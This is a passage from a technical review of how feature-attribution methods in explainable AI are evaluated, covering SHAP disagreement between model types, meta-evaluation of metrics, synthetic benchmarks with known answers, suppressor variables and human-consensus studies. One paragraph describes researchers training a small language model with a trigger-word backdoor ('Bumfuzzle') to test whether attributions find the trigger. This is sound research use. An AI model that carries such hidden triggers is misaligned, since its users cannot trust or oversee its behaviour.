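Even with a single explanation method, attributions can depend on the choice of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. The models had similar average accuracy, from 79% for logistic regression to 83% for XGBoost, a program for gradient boosted trees. Thackshanaramana then compared the models' SHAP attributions in pairs, using only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total.

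In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons, the models' three most important features differed by at least one.

For people in the COMPAS data, the top feature was prior convictions with XGBoost and age with logistic regression, even when both models predicted a high risk of reoffending. In census data on income, sex was consistently among the top features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. An auditor looking for discrimination could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the model.

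A further experiment added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that model type is the main cause of the disagreement. The table supports this for linear and tree models, but two neural networks disagree almost as often as models of different types do.

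The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the main experiment changed the explanation method along with the model. It used exact Tree SHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples for logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both model types on five datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, but using one method throughout may also have contributed.

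Another experiment tried to rule out chance differences in training by comparing two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their rank correlation was exactly 1, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no randomness, so the two models were almost certainly identical. The correlation of 0.73 between XGBoost and LightGBM, a similar program, is a fairer comparison.

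The paper also offers a proof that, with unlimited data, the gap persists if the features interact and disappears if they don't. The second claim is too strong. A tree can learn that risk is high at both very low and very high blood pressure, and a linear model can't, even though this pattern involves no interaction.

SHAP may still have explained both models correctly. As $10a$ and $60a - 50b$ show in the copied-feature example, models that make the same predictions can have different correct attributions. The models in this study may differ even more, since only their predicted classes had to match: one might put a person's risk at 51% and another at 95%.

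The disagreement does matter to anyone using a model to learn about the world. For this use, Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models for a given prediction. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5.

### Testing the metrics themselves

If metrics disagree about which method is best, it makes sense to test the metrics. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al., 2020) does this using ideas from psychological testing. It applies a measure of agreement between raters, with images in place of raters, to check whether a metric ranks the explanation methods consistently from image to image. If a metric scores method P higher on half the images and method Q higher on the other half, the winner depends on which images are in the sample.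 The paper also checks whether metrics that claim to measure the same thing produce similar results.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) report in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that two faithfulness metrics proved unreliable when checked. One, region perturbation, removes the most important regions of an image first. The other correlates attributions with the drop in the model's output.

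MetaQuantus, the tool introduced in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tests how a metric reacts to noise in the input or in the model's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, a good metric's scores should stay about the same and the methods should keep their order. If the noise is strong enough to change the class, the scores should change, and the undisturbed explanations should score higher than the disturbed ones. MetaQuantus rates each of these four requirements from 0 to 1 and averages them. Klotz and colleagues ran the test on their ten metrics:

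| Metric | Property | MetaQuantus score |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Robustness | 0.79 |
| Average sensitivity | Robustness | 0.68 |
| Randomised weights | Randomisation | 0.68 |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.63 |
| Comparison of two classes | Randomisation | 0.60 |
| IROF | Faithfulness | 0.60 |
| Sparseness | Complexity | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Faithfulness | 0.56 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Localisation | 0.52 |
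| Top-k intersection | Localisation | 0.51 |

A metric that gave every explanation the same score would satisfy both requirements for weak noise and neither for strong noise, so it would get 0.5. The two localisation metrics score only slightly higher. A single forest may fill a whole satellite image, so any highlighted pixel lies on the right object and every explanation gets a perfect localisation score.

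A metric's settings can matter as much as the choice of metric. On one dataset, IROF scored 0.58 when it removed the most important segments first and filled them with uniform random values, and 0.75 when it removed the least important first and filled them with the mean.

A high MetaQuantus score doesn't make a metric valid, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge. Average sensitivity, the robustness metric on which random numbers ranked first on two datasets, has one of the highest MetaQuantus scores in the table. It responds consistently to noise but still gives good scores to explanations that contain no information.

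The two sets of tests don't clearly agree either. When MetaQuantus's developers used it to test ten faithfulness metrics, pixel flipping did best, but pixel flipping is very similar to region perturbation, which failed Tomsett and colleagues' checks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that both approaches assume what a good metric should do.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested metrics on explanations that they considered perfect. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, one with plain backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds. To explain a prediction, they gave credit only to the pixels that the tree tested on the way to its answer. They then scored these explanations with region perturbation, infidelity and two correlation metrics. No metric gave a perfect score, and the closest was 30% off. They conclude that current metrics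 aren't reliable enough for real use.

That conclusion depends on the explanations being perfect, which is doubtful. The tree's structure shows which pixels it tested, but not how to divide the credit among them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues based the division on impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each question. In Model A, the fever question reduces the variance of the scores by 400, and the cough question reduces it by 1,600 among the patients who reach it. Dividing credit by these numbers would give cough more, although the two symptoms play identical roles.

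A perfect score may also be impossible. In the earlier infidelity example with Model A, even the best attributions have an infidelity of about 711, so a score above 0 doesn't necessarily mean the metric is faulty.

Yilun Zhou and Julie Shah pointed out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) that if a metric can score any ranking of the words in a text, a computer can search directly for the ranking with the best score. They saw this as a reason to use the search as an explanation method, rather than as a flaw in the metric. If the metric defines a good explanation, there is little reason to prefer LIME or SHAP, which only happen to score well on it. Anyone who still prefers them must want something from an explanation that the metric doesn't measure, such as attributions of the right size.

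### Do metrics need to agree?

Disagreement between metrics is a problem only if they are supposed to measure the same thing. BEExAI found that LIME gives the most concise explanations and Shapley values are usually the most faithful, and both can be true. Expected Gradients can also be robust while spreading credit over many pixels. Averaging such scores into one ranking hides the choice of how much weight to give each property, which depends on what the user needs.

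This defence is less convincing for metrics that share a name or a purpose, but it often still applies. On the census income data, Naretto and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on two measures of how well an explanation reflects an XGBoost model:

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Fidelity measures how often a simple model built from the explanation makes the same decision as the original. LIME fits such a model, so its high score is expected. Faithfulness measures whether removing the features with the most credit hurts the original model's performance most. A simple model can copy the decisions well while dividing the credit badly, for example when two features carry nearly the same information.

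LATEC's faithfulness metrics show similar differences. IROF hides whole segments, and its top two methods were Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which both highlight broad regions. ROAD hides separate pixels and fills them in from their neighbours, and its top two were attention methods that ranked 15th and 16th on IROF. An explanation can identify the right region of an image but rank the pixels in it poorly.

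Some disputes are about what an explanation should be faithful to. *EXACT* (2024) argues that the faithfulness and robustness metrics in toolkits such as OpenXAI and Quantus can give high scores to explanations that credit suppressor variables, which only help a model cancel out noise. Such explanations are faithful to the model, but they would mislead someone studying the causes of a disease.

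## Can models with known workings supply the right answer?

Researchers can know the right attributions if they design the task themselves. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) describe an early example in which Cortez and Embrechts generated 1,000 records with four features, made the outcome a weighted sum of those features and trained a model to predict it. If the model learns the sum, the weights show how much each feature should count, and a method's error is the distance between its attributions and those the weights imply.

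But a trained model may predict the outcome in some other way, and then the weights describe the data and not the model. Researchers can remove this doubt by building the model by hand as well, although a hand-built model is less like the models people use.

### Building the data

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) introduced XAI-Bench in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. It is a set of synthetic datasets in which every pair of features has the same correlation. They compute the outcome with a known formula and train a model to predict it. Because they know the distribution of the features, they can calculate the model's expected output given any subset of them, which they could only estimate with real data. They use these expected outputs to compute the conditional Shapley values, and one of their scores is the correlation between those values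 and a method's attributions.

As earlier examples showed, conditional values can credit a feature the model doesn't use. This can happen in XAI-Bench's linear datasets, whose formula gives the first feature a weight of zero. When the features are correlated, the "right answer" still gives that feature some of the credit.

SHAPR, a version of SHAP for correlated features, scored 0.93 on a neural network trained on data with ρ = 0.5, compared with 0.81 for SHAP, 0.71 for LIME and 0.53 for MAPLE. This confirms that SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values well, but someone who wants attributions that are true to the model would need a different test.

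Liu and colleagues also found that explanations became less faithful as the correlation between features rose. On linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 on a faithfulness metric when the features were independent, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation (ρ) reached 0.99. Part of the fall may come from the metric, because it imputes hidden features, which barely changes the output when the features are nearly identical. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on XAI-Bench and found that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE beat the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. Exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features, which keeps this kind of benchmark small.

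### Checking for a pattern

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) collects 22 tests from earlier papers and checks only for a pattern, such as equal credit for two features, rather than exact values. Two of the tests reuse the fever and cough scenarios, Models A and B, with XGBoost models trained on 20,000 synthetic examples. On Model A, a method gets full marks if fever and cough get equal attributions and none if they differ by more than one point. On Model B, it passes if cough gets more than fever. By the attributions calculated earlier, Shapley values pass both tests and Saabas fails both.

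However, patterns are easy to satisfy. A method that gave each symptom 1 point would pass on Model A, and one that gave cough 1,000 points would pass on Model B.

On the fidelity tests, which include these two, exact Shapley values and Kernel SHAP scored 100%, LIME 89%, Saabas 60% and random attributions 13%. Tree SHAP scored only 64%, which is odd because it also computes Shapley values. Belaid and colleagues don't discuss individual scores, and they ran each test only once, with default settings.

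They also try to leave out any test for which two opposite explanations could both be correct. At least one of their tests, from Sundararajan and Najmi, seems to break this rule. It requires a method to give no credit to a feature the model doesn't use, so conditional Shapley values can fail it by design.

Another test uses a model that is biased by race on real records but behaves fairly on artificial ones. A method gets full marks if it ranks race first. Random attributions scored 50%, but Kernel SHAP scored 11% and LIME 0% because both work by running the model on artificial records. This is a real weakness in the two methods that would be hard to detect without knowing how the model worked.

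### Building the model too

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each computes exactly the function they want. They pair the networks with datasets and compare these pairs to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on individual parts of a program.

One test covers interactions between a number $x$ and a yes-or-no feature $c$ that changes the weight on $x$. In a credit model, for instance, salary might matter more for older applicants. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c$ is 0 and 3 when $c$ is 1. For an applicant with $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 6. The test then works as follows:

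1. Set $x$ to 0 and leave $c$ at 1. The output falls from 6 to 0, so the expected attribution for $x$ is 6.
2. Set $c$ to 0 as well. The output stays at 0, so the expected attribution for $c$ is 0.
3. Run the explanation method and average the squared differences between its attributions and the expected ones.

With the same baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 4 for $x$ and 2 for $c$. Their score is ½[(4 − 6)² + (2 − 0)²] = 4, where 0 is perfect. Exact Shapley values therefore fail this test even though the function is fully known.

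The reason is that Lee and colleagues' procedure amounts to revealing the features in a single order, $c$ and then $x$. In another of their tests, $c$ cancels the effect of $x$, much as a recent dose of a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. There they derive the expected attributions in the opposite order. If $x$ adds 6 on its own and nothing when $c$ is 1, the possible answers are:

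| Order of revealing | Interaction test: $x$, $c$ | Cancellation test: $x$, $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ first | 2, 4 | **6, −6** |
| $c$ first | **6, 0** | 0, 0 |
| Average of both (Shapley) | 4, 2 | 3, −3 |

XAI-Units treats the bold entries as correct. Every row adds up to the output, and knowing the function gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Like the fixed order in the first section, the bold entries lack the symmetry of Shapley values.

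The choice of convention affects the results. On the hand-built cancellation network, gradient methods give both features zero, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a known limitation of gradients. But revealing $c$ first, as they do in the interaction test, also gives both features zero. Many people would still prefer an explanation that shows the two effects cancelling, since it tells them more. That is a reason to choose a convention that shows the cancellation, but the function itself doesn't determine which convention to use.

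A test's expected answer can also contradict the test's purpose. Lee and colleagues include a test for features for which zero is a meaningful value, such as heart rate, and say that a feature with that value should ideally get a non-zero attribution. But they calculate the expected attribution as the change in output when the feature is set to zero. If the feature is already zero, the output doesn't change, so the expected attribution is zero.

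Some tests need no such convention. In one, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class. The network converts these scores into probabilities using softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores, so these features can't affect the prediction and should get no credit. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used Captum software, had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it. Unit tests work best in cases like this, because almost any definition of a good attribution would give the same answer.

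### An answer about the data or about the model?

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) returned to trained models for a benchmark of tabular data. Each of its three tasks has 20 features and three classes. Each example belongs to the class with the highest score, and only five or six of the features affect the scores. The scores are weighted sums in the linear task, mixtures of curves and products in the sparse task, and mostly products of pairs of features in the interaction task.

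Katakam also introduced the method being tested, AGOP-IxG. It multiplies the model's gradient for one input by a matrix that summarises the gradients over the training data, which is meant to filter out noise. It then multiplies the result by the input's distance from the average. The table gives the rank correlation with the expected attributions and the share of credit given to irrelevant features.

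| Method | Correlation: linear | Correlation: sparse | Correlation: interaction | Irrelevant: linear | Irrelevant: sparse | Irrelevant: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 30% | 46% | 54% |

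AGOP-IxG leads in every column, but two methods beat it at finding the most important features, each in one task. LIME found 92% of them in the linear task, against 90% for AGOP-IxG, and SHAP was ahead by 0.001 in the sparse task. Katakam then used ROAR on two real datasets, where all five methods scored within 0.01 of one another. AGOP-IxG came last on the income data and third on the credit data.

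The expected attributions again depend on a convention. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam multiplies the slope of the true score by the input. One of the scores includes $\sin(x_0)$, which has a slope of zero at its peak, so the expected attribution there is zero even though the term adds the most to the score at that point. This convention resembles AGOP-IxG's formula, but that can't fully explain the method's lead, because plain gradient × input resembles the convention even more closely and did much worse.

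For the linear task, the expected attributions use only the weights for the winning class. A feature with the same weight for all three classes would get credit, although it could never change which class wins. In the XAI-Units softmax test, the expected attribution for such a feature is zero, so expected attributions can conflict between benchmarks even when the functions are fully known.

The credit that explanations give to irrelevant features is also hard to interpret. Katakam added random noise to the scores that determine the class, yet the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, compared with about 84% on new data in the nonlinear tasks. They must have memorised some of the noise, and they may have used the irrelevant features to do it. If so, an explanation that gives those features some credit could be faithful to the network. Katakam makes this point about wrong predictions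 and excludes them from the scores, but the networks could also use irrelevant features when their predictions are right.

### Features that only cancel noise

A model can also predict better by using a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of blood pressure that is due to age. Age is then a suppressor variable, which means that it does not predict the disease by itself but can be used to remove noise from a feature that does.

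Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. Let $z$ be 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the rest. Age shifts blood pressure by $x_2$, and the measured blood pressure, relative to the average, is $x_1 = z + x_2$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly. If $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

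| Disease $z$ | Age effect $x_2$ | Blood pressure $x_1$ | Output $x_1 - x_2$ | Marginal Shapley values: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional Shapley values: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

Half of the patients in each age group have the disease, so a guess based on age alone is right 50% of the time. A guess based on blood pressure alone is right 75% of the time, and a guess based on both is always right. Yet for the young patient in the second row, the marginal Shapley values give age all the credit, and the conditional values still give it half.

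Tests that hide a feature don't reveal a problem with these explanations. If we replace age with its average of 0, the model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, so age looks important. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for a general version of this model and show that gradients and permutation importance also assign importance to the suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports the same for LIME, Integrated Gradients and LRP.

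The Pattern method replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example, the covariance is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age, so Pattern gives age no weight. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to single predictions of nonlinear models by converting the weights from LIME, Kernel SHAP or a gradient method in a similar way.

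They tested it on a set of image tasks that also forms the core of *EXACT*. A network must tell T-shaped from L-shaped Tetris blocks against a noisy background. In some versions the noise is smooth, so a network can use the background pixels next to a shape to estimate and subtract the noise on top of it. In these tasks, only the pixels of the shapes count as correct, and one of the scores is the share of the total attribution that falls on them.

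*EXACT* reports that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines on such tasks and can do worse than simple edge detectors. Gjølbye and colleagues' method consistently outperformed the others. But *EXACT* acknowledges that trained networks use suppressors. A low score may therefore mean either that an explanation is wrong about the network or that it correctly describes a network that uses the background.

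### Should a suppressor count as important?

Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should get a significant non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, a requirement they call the statistical association property. Their argument is based on what people want explanations for. A doctor may reject a good model after seeing that it gives weight to an irrelevant feature. A scientist looking for causes of the disease may waste time on age. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex can't tell whether the model discriminates or is removing a sex-related distortion from another feature, such as a biased test score.

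One reply is that the model does use age. Changing $x_2$ from −1 to 1 while blood pressure stays the same lowers the output by 2, and an explanation that left age out would hide this from anyone who needed to know how a wrongly recorded age affects the prediction. The attribution for the young patient also makes sense as a description of the model, which predicts disease because average blood pressure is high for someone so young. A method that gave age no credit and still satisfied local accuracy would have to attribute the whole prediction to a blood pressure that is exactly average.

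Haufe and colleagues accept much of this. They write that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model actually uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. They object to people drawing conclusions about the world from explanations that describe only the model. This objection draws on the same distinction between being true to the model and true to the data, but it extends beyond the choice of Shapley values, since even conditional Shapley values give credit to age in this example.

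The proposed requirement also has a problem. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is independently up half the time. Neither switch alone is associated with the light, because the light is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. As worded, the requirement forbids giving either switch any credit, although together they determine whether the light is on.

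One of the tasks in *EXACT* has this structure. Every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. No single pixel in the shapes is associated with the class, but *EXACT* counts all of them as correct. That seems right, but it depends on knowing that the shapes are the signal and the background is noise, and can't be derived from how each pixel is associated with the class. Researchers know which parts are signal in images they built, but usually don't know this for real data.

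*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LIME, LRP and several other methods all assigned importance to suppressors in simulated data. It says that how much this distorts explanations in real applications is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Do the results carry over to large trained models?

Lee and colleagues directly checked the first step, from hand-built to trained networks, by training ordinary networks on the same data and scoring the explanations against the same expected attributions. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

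| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

In both tests, Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values swap ranks when the network is trained instead of built by hand. The gap between them was large for the hand-built networks, but for the trained ones it is so small that it could be chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so the gradients rarely vanish completely. The hand-built network may therefore have exaggerated the weakness of gradient methods. The expected attributions also fit the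 trained networks less well, because those networks only approximate the intended function.

Kernel SHAP's large errors probably don't reflect a general weakness either. Lee and colleagues attribute them to its use of a linear model, but too few samples is a more likely cause, because sampled Shapley values estimate the same quantity and did much better.

Lee and colleagues also trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both did so reliably, but the second was trained more aggressively, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from about 50% to 8%. They scored each attribution method by the share of credit it gave to the trigger word. Removing one word at a time scored 1.00 on the second model and 0.08 on the first, while sampled Shapley values scored 0.67 and 0.06. The five methods ranked in the same order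 on both models. Knowing what triggers a model's reply also doesn't establish how much each word contributes to its internal calculation.

Larger networks may have problems that small models don't. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. Given a random dog photograph and a random cat photograph, they rated the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time on similar images, but 79% of the time when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

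A useful explanation should therefore highlight the watermark more for these networks than for the others. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, and found almost no difference between the networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much credit the watermarked area got, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had indicated the class in training. All five methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks.

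Some of that credit may be deserved, since an unfamiliar watermark can affect a network's output. The networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse when watermarks appeared, with the same measure falling from 90% to 87%. Networks trained on the evenly spread watermark may have used it as a suppressor, cancelling it out. Theory based on suppressors predicts more credit for the watermark in those networks than in networks that had never seen it, but Clark and colleagues found that such differences were tiny compared with the effect of the watermark being visible. The two-variable example correctly shows that a method can credit an uninformative feature, but it doesn't predict which effect will matter most in a large image network.

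A method's failure on a small model is therefore better evidence about large models than its success is. If a method credits a suppressor in a two-feature linear model, there is no guarantee that every feature it credits in a larger model is related to the outcome. The error in DeepLIFT's software affects any network to which people apply that code in the same way. Passing a test on a small model doesn't show that a method will work on a large one, so Haufe and colleagues describe benchmarks with known answers as only partial validation.

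*Scrutinizing XAI* recommends simulations with realistic data from the field where people will use the explanations. One dataset in *EXACT* comes close, with brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults to which artificial lesions were added. The network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones. In earlier experiments with these scans, explanations were better for networks with more extensive pre-training and for those pre-trained on the same collection of scans. A method's score therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, even when the data are realistic and the lesions are known.

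## How are people's explanations of simple models collected and scored?

Some researchers have asked people how to divide credit among a function's inputs, because knowing exactly what the function does doesn't settle the question. Most people can follow a rule such as "add 6 points if the patient has both a fever and a cough", and they may have a view on how many of the 6 points each symptom should get, whereas nobody can say offhand how to divide the credit in a model made of 530 trees.

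In 2017, Lundberg and Lee stated the premise that a good explanation of a model should agree with those of people who understand it. If a method gives odd answers for a model people understand, there is less reason to trust it on a model they don't. They and their colleagues ran three studies based on this premise, all with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks.

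| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 for one puzzle, 52 for the other | 34 | 33 |
| Results to explain | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| What participants divided | A sickness score and a sum of money | A rise in disease risk | A sickness score |
| Methods compared | SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT | SHAP, Saabas | Eight, including SHAP and Saabas |

### A sickness score and three men

In the first puzzle of 2017, a patient's sickness score is 5 with a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people explained the score of 2. The puzzle is awkward because each symptom raises the score when it comes first and lowers it when it comes second:

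| Order of revealing | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 5 | −3 |
| Cough first | −3 | 5 |
| Average of both (Shapley) | 1 | 1 |

LIME can give a very different answer because it gives more weight to altered copies that are closer to the patient. Suppose the patient's record has a weight of 1 and each hidden symptom halves the weight. The best-fitting linear model then gives each symptom −⅓. The attributions are negative because the copies with one symptom hidden score 5, compared with the patient's 2, and have more weight than the copy with both hidden, which scores 0. A negative attribution fairly describes what happens when one symptom is removed, but it doesn't explain how the score gets from 0 with neither symptom to 2 with both. LIME's actual weights depend on its settings, and with equal weights on all four copies it would give 1 and 1, like SHAP.

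The second puzzle is a short story about three men who earn money according to the best score any of them achieves. The first man answers five questions correctly, the second four and the third none, so they earn $5. Fifty-two people divided the $5 among the three men.

To find the Shapley values, we let the men join one at a time and pay each whatever he adds to the best score so far. The third man never adds anything. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second man joins first, he adds $4 and the first man adds the remaining $1. The average payments over all joining orders are $3, $2 and $0.

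A quicker way to see this is that either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, so they share it equally, and only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar. Lundberg and Lee sort the inputs by size in this way in an algorithm for the maximum of $M$ inputs, so its running time grows with $M^2$ instead of $M2^M$.

The story matters for real models because many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values. Sharing credit among the inputs to such a layer was an open problem for DeepLIFT. A rule that gave all the credit to the largest value would pay the first man $5 and the second nothing, although the second could have earned $4 without the first.

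For each puzzle, Lundberg and Lee took the most common answer as the human explanation and plotted it beside the methods' attributions. They could apply DeepLIFT only to the second puzzle. They report "a much stronger agreement" between people and SHAP than between people and the other methods, but don't quantify it. People may also have reached similar answers in other ways. For instance, paying the men in proportion to their correct answers gives $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which is close to the Shapley split.

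### Sixty points of risk

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the tree for Model A, which gives a high score only to patients with both a fever and a cough. The researchers described the score as the risk of a certain disease. A person's risk had risen from 20 to 80 after both symptoms were discovered, and the participants divided the 60-point increase between fever and cough as they saw fit. The researchers did not select participants for knowledge of machine learning.

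Because the participants knew the starting value of 20, they were dividing the same 60 points as SHAP and Saabas.

The released answers were:

| Fever / cough | Participants | Calculation that gives this split |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 12 | Shapley values |
| 40 / 20 | 8 | Revealing cough first |
| 20 / 40 | 4 | Revealing fever first, as Saabas does |
| Another split that adds up to 60 | 4 | |
| Numbers that don't add up to 60 | 6 | |

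More participants chose the equal split (35%) than any other, and Lundberg and colleagues conclude that it was the most intuitive. The next largest group gave fever more credit. The tree checks for fever first, so these people may have taken the first check to be the most important. Only four people chose the Saabas split, half as many as chose the reverse.

The answer form accepted any numbers, including ones that didn't add up to 60, so the study could show whether people satisfy local accuracy without being forced to. Of the 34 participants, 28 did. The other six may have made arithmetic mistakes, or they may have rated each symptom's importance separately instead of dividing up a total.

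This study scores the methods only by counting the people who gave the same answer. That works for a single prediction and two methods, but it treats every wrong answer alike. A method that returned 31 and 29 would have matched few people, if any, and looked worse than Saabas.

### Four models and three patients

The third study, from the paper that introduced TreeExplainer, covers more cases and has a numerical score. Lundberg and colleagues made four decision trees, each two questions deep, that produce a "sickness score". They asked 33 English-speaking people in the US to divide the blame for each score among fever, cough and headache.

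In every model, a fever and a cough add 2 points each. The AND, OR and XOR ("exclusive or") models also add a bonus of 6 points for certain combinations of the two, and are named after the rule for the bonus. The fourth model, SUM, has no bonus. The participants didn't know these names.

Each person judged three patients per model: one with neither a fever nor a cough, one with only a cough, and one with both. If everyone answered every question, there would be 396 answers. No patient had only a fever, presumably because the rules treat the two symptoms alike, so the answers should mirror those for a cough.

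All the patients have a headache, but none of the models uses it. People and methods could therefore mistakenly attribute part of the score to a symptom that is present but has no effect. Satisfying missingness rules out this mistake for a method, but people could still make it because the form let them put any number in any field. They only had to avoid leaving the fields blank when the score was above zero.

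The preprint's wording of the OR rule looks like a slip. It applies the bonus when either symptom is present "but not both", which is the usual definition of XOR and would make the two models identical. But SHAP's *experiments.py* lists separate tests for OR and XOR, and the preprint reports different results for them. For the patient with both symptoms, Saabas is 5.99 points away from the human answer under OR and 11.98 points away under XOR. These distances fit a patient who scores 10 under OR and 4 under XOR, so the OR bonus must apply when at least one symptom is present.

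The table below shows the twelve scenarios with that correction applied. Each cell gives the patient's score, then the most common way of dividing it among fever, cough and headache.

| Model | Bonus of 6 points if the patient has | Neither symptom | Cough only | Fever and cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both symptoms | 0: 0/0/0 | 2: 0/2/0 | 10: 5/5/0 |
| OR | At least one symptom | 0: 0/0/0 | 8: 0/8/0 | 10: 5/5/0 |
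| XOR | Exactly one symptom | 0: 0/0/0 | 8: 0/8/0 | 4: 2/2/0 |
| SUM | (no bonus) | 0: 0/0/0 | 2: 0/2/0 | 4: 2/2/0 |

The last column covers patients with both symptoms. Under AND, the bonus requires both symptoms. Under OR, either symptom is enough for the bonus, so the second one adds only its own 2 points. Under XOR, the second symptom cancels the bonus, so a patient with both symptoms scores less than one with only a cough. The 2017 sickness score follows the same pattern with smaller numbers. In all four models, the most common answer was an equal split, although the symptoms combine differently in each.

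### Turning answers into a score

For each of the twelve scenarios, Lundberg and colleagues took the allocation people gave most often as the human consensus and treated it as ground truth.

Using the most common answer instead of the average avoids a consensus that nobody chose. If half of the participants blamed only the fever and half blamed only the cough, the average would be an equal split. But the most common answer can come from a minority. Applied to the 2018 study, this rule would make 30/30 the consensus, which 12 of 34 people gave. The rule also counts only exact matches, so it favours round numbers. The Shapley values in all three studies are whole numbers, which makes them easier for participants to match.

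A method's score in each scenario is its total distance from the consensus:

$$d = \sum_{i} |h_i - \phi_i|$$

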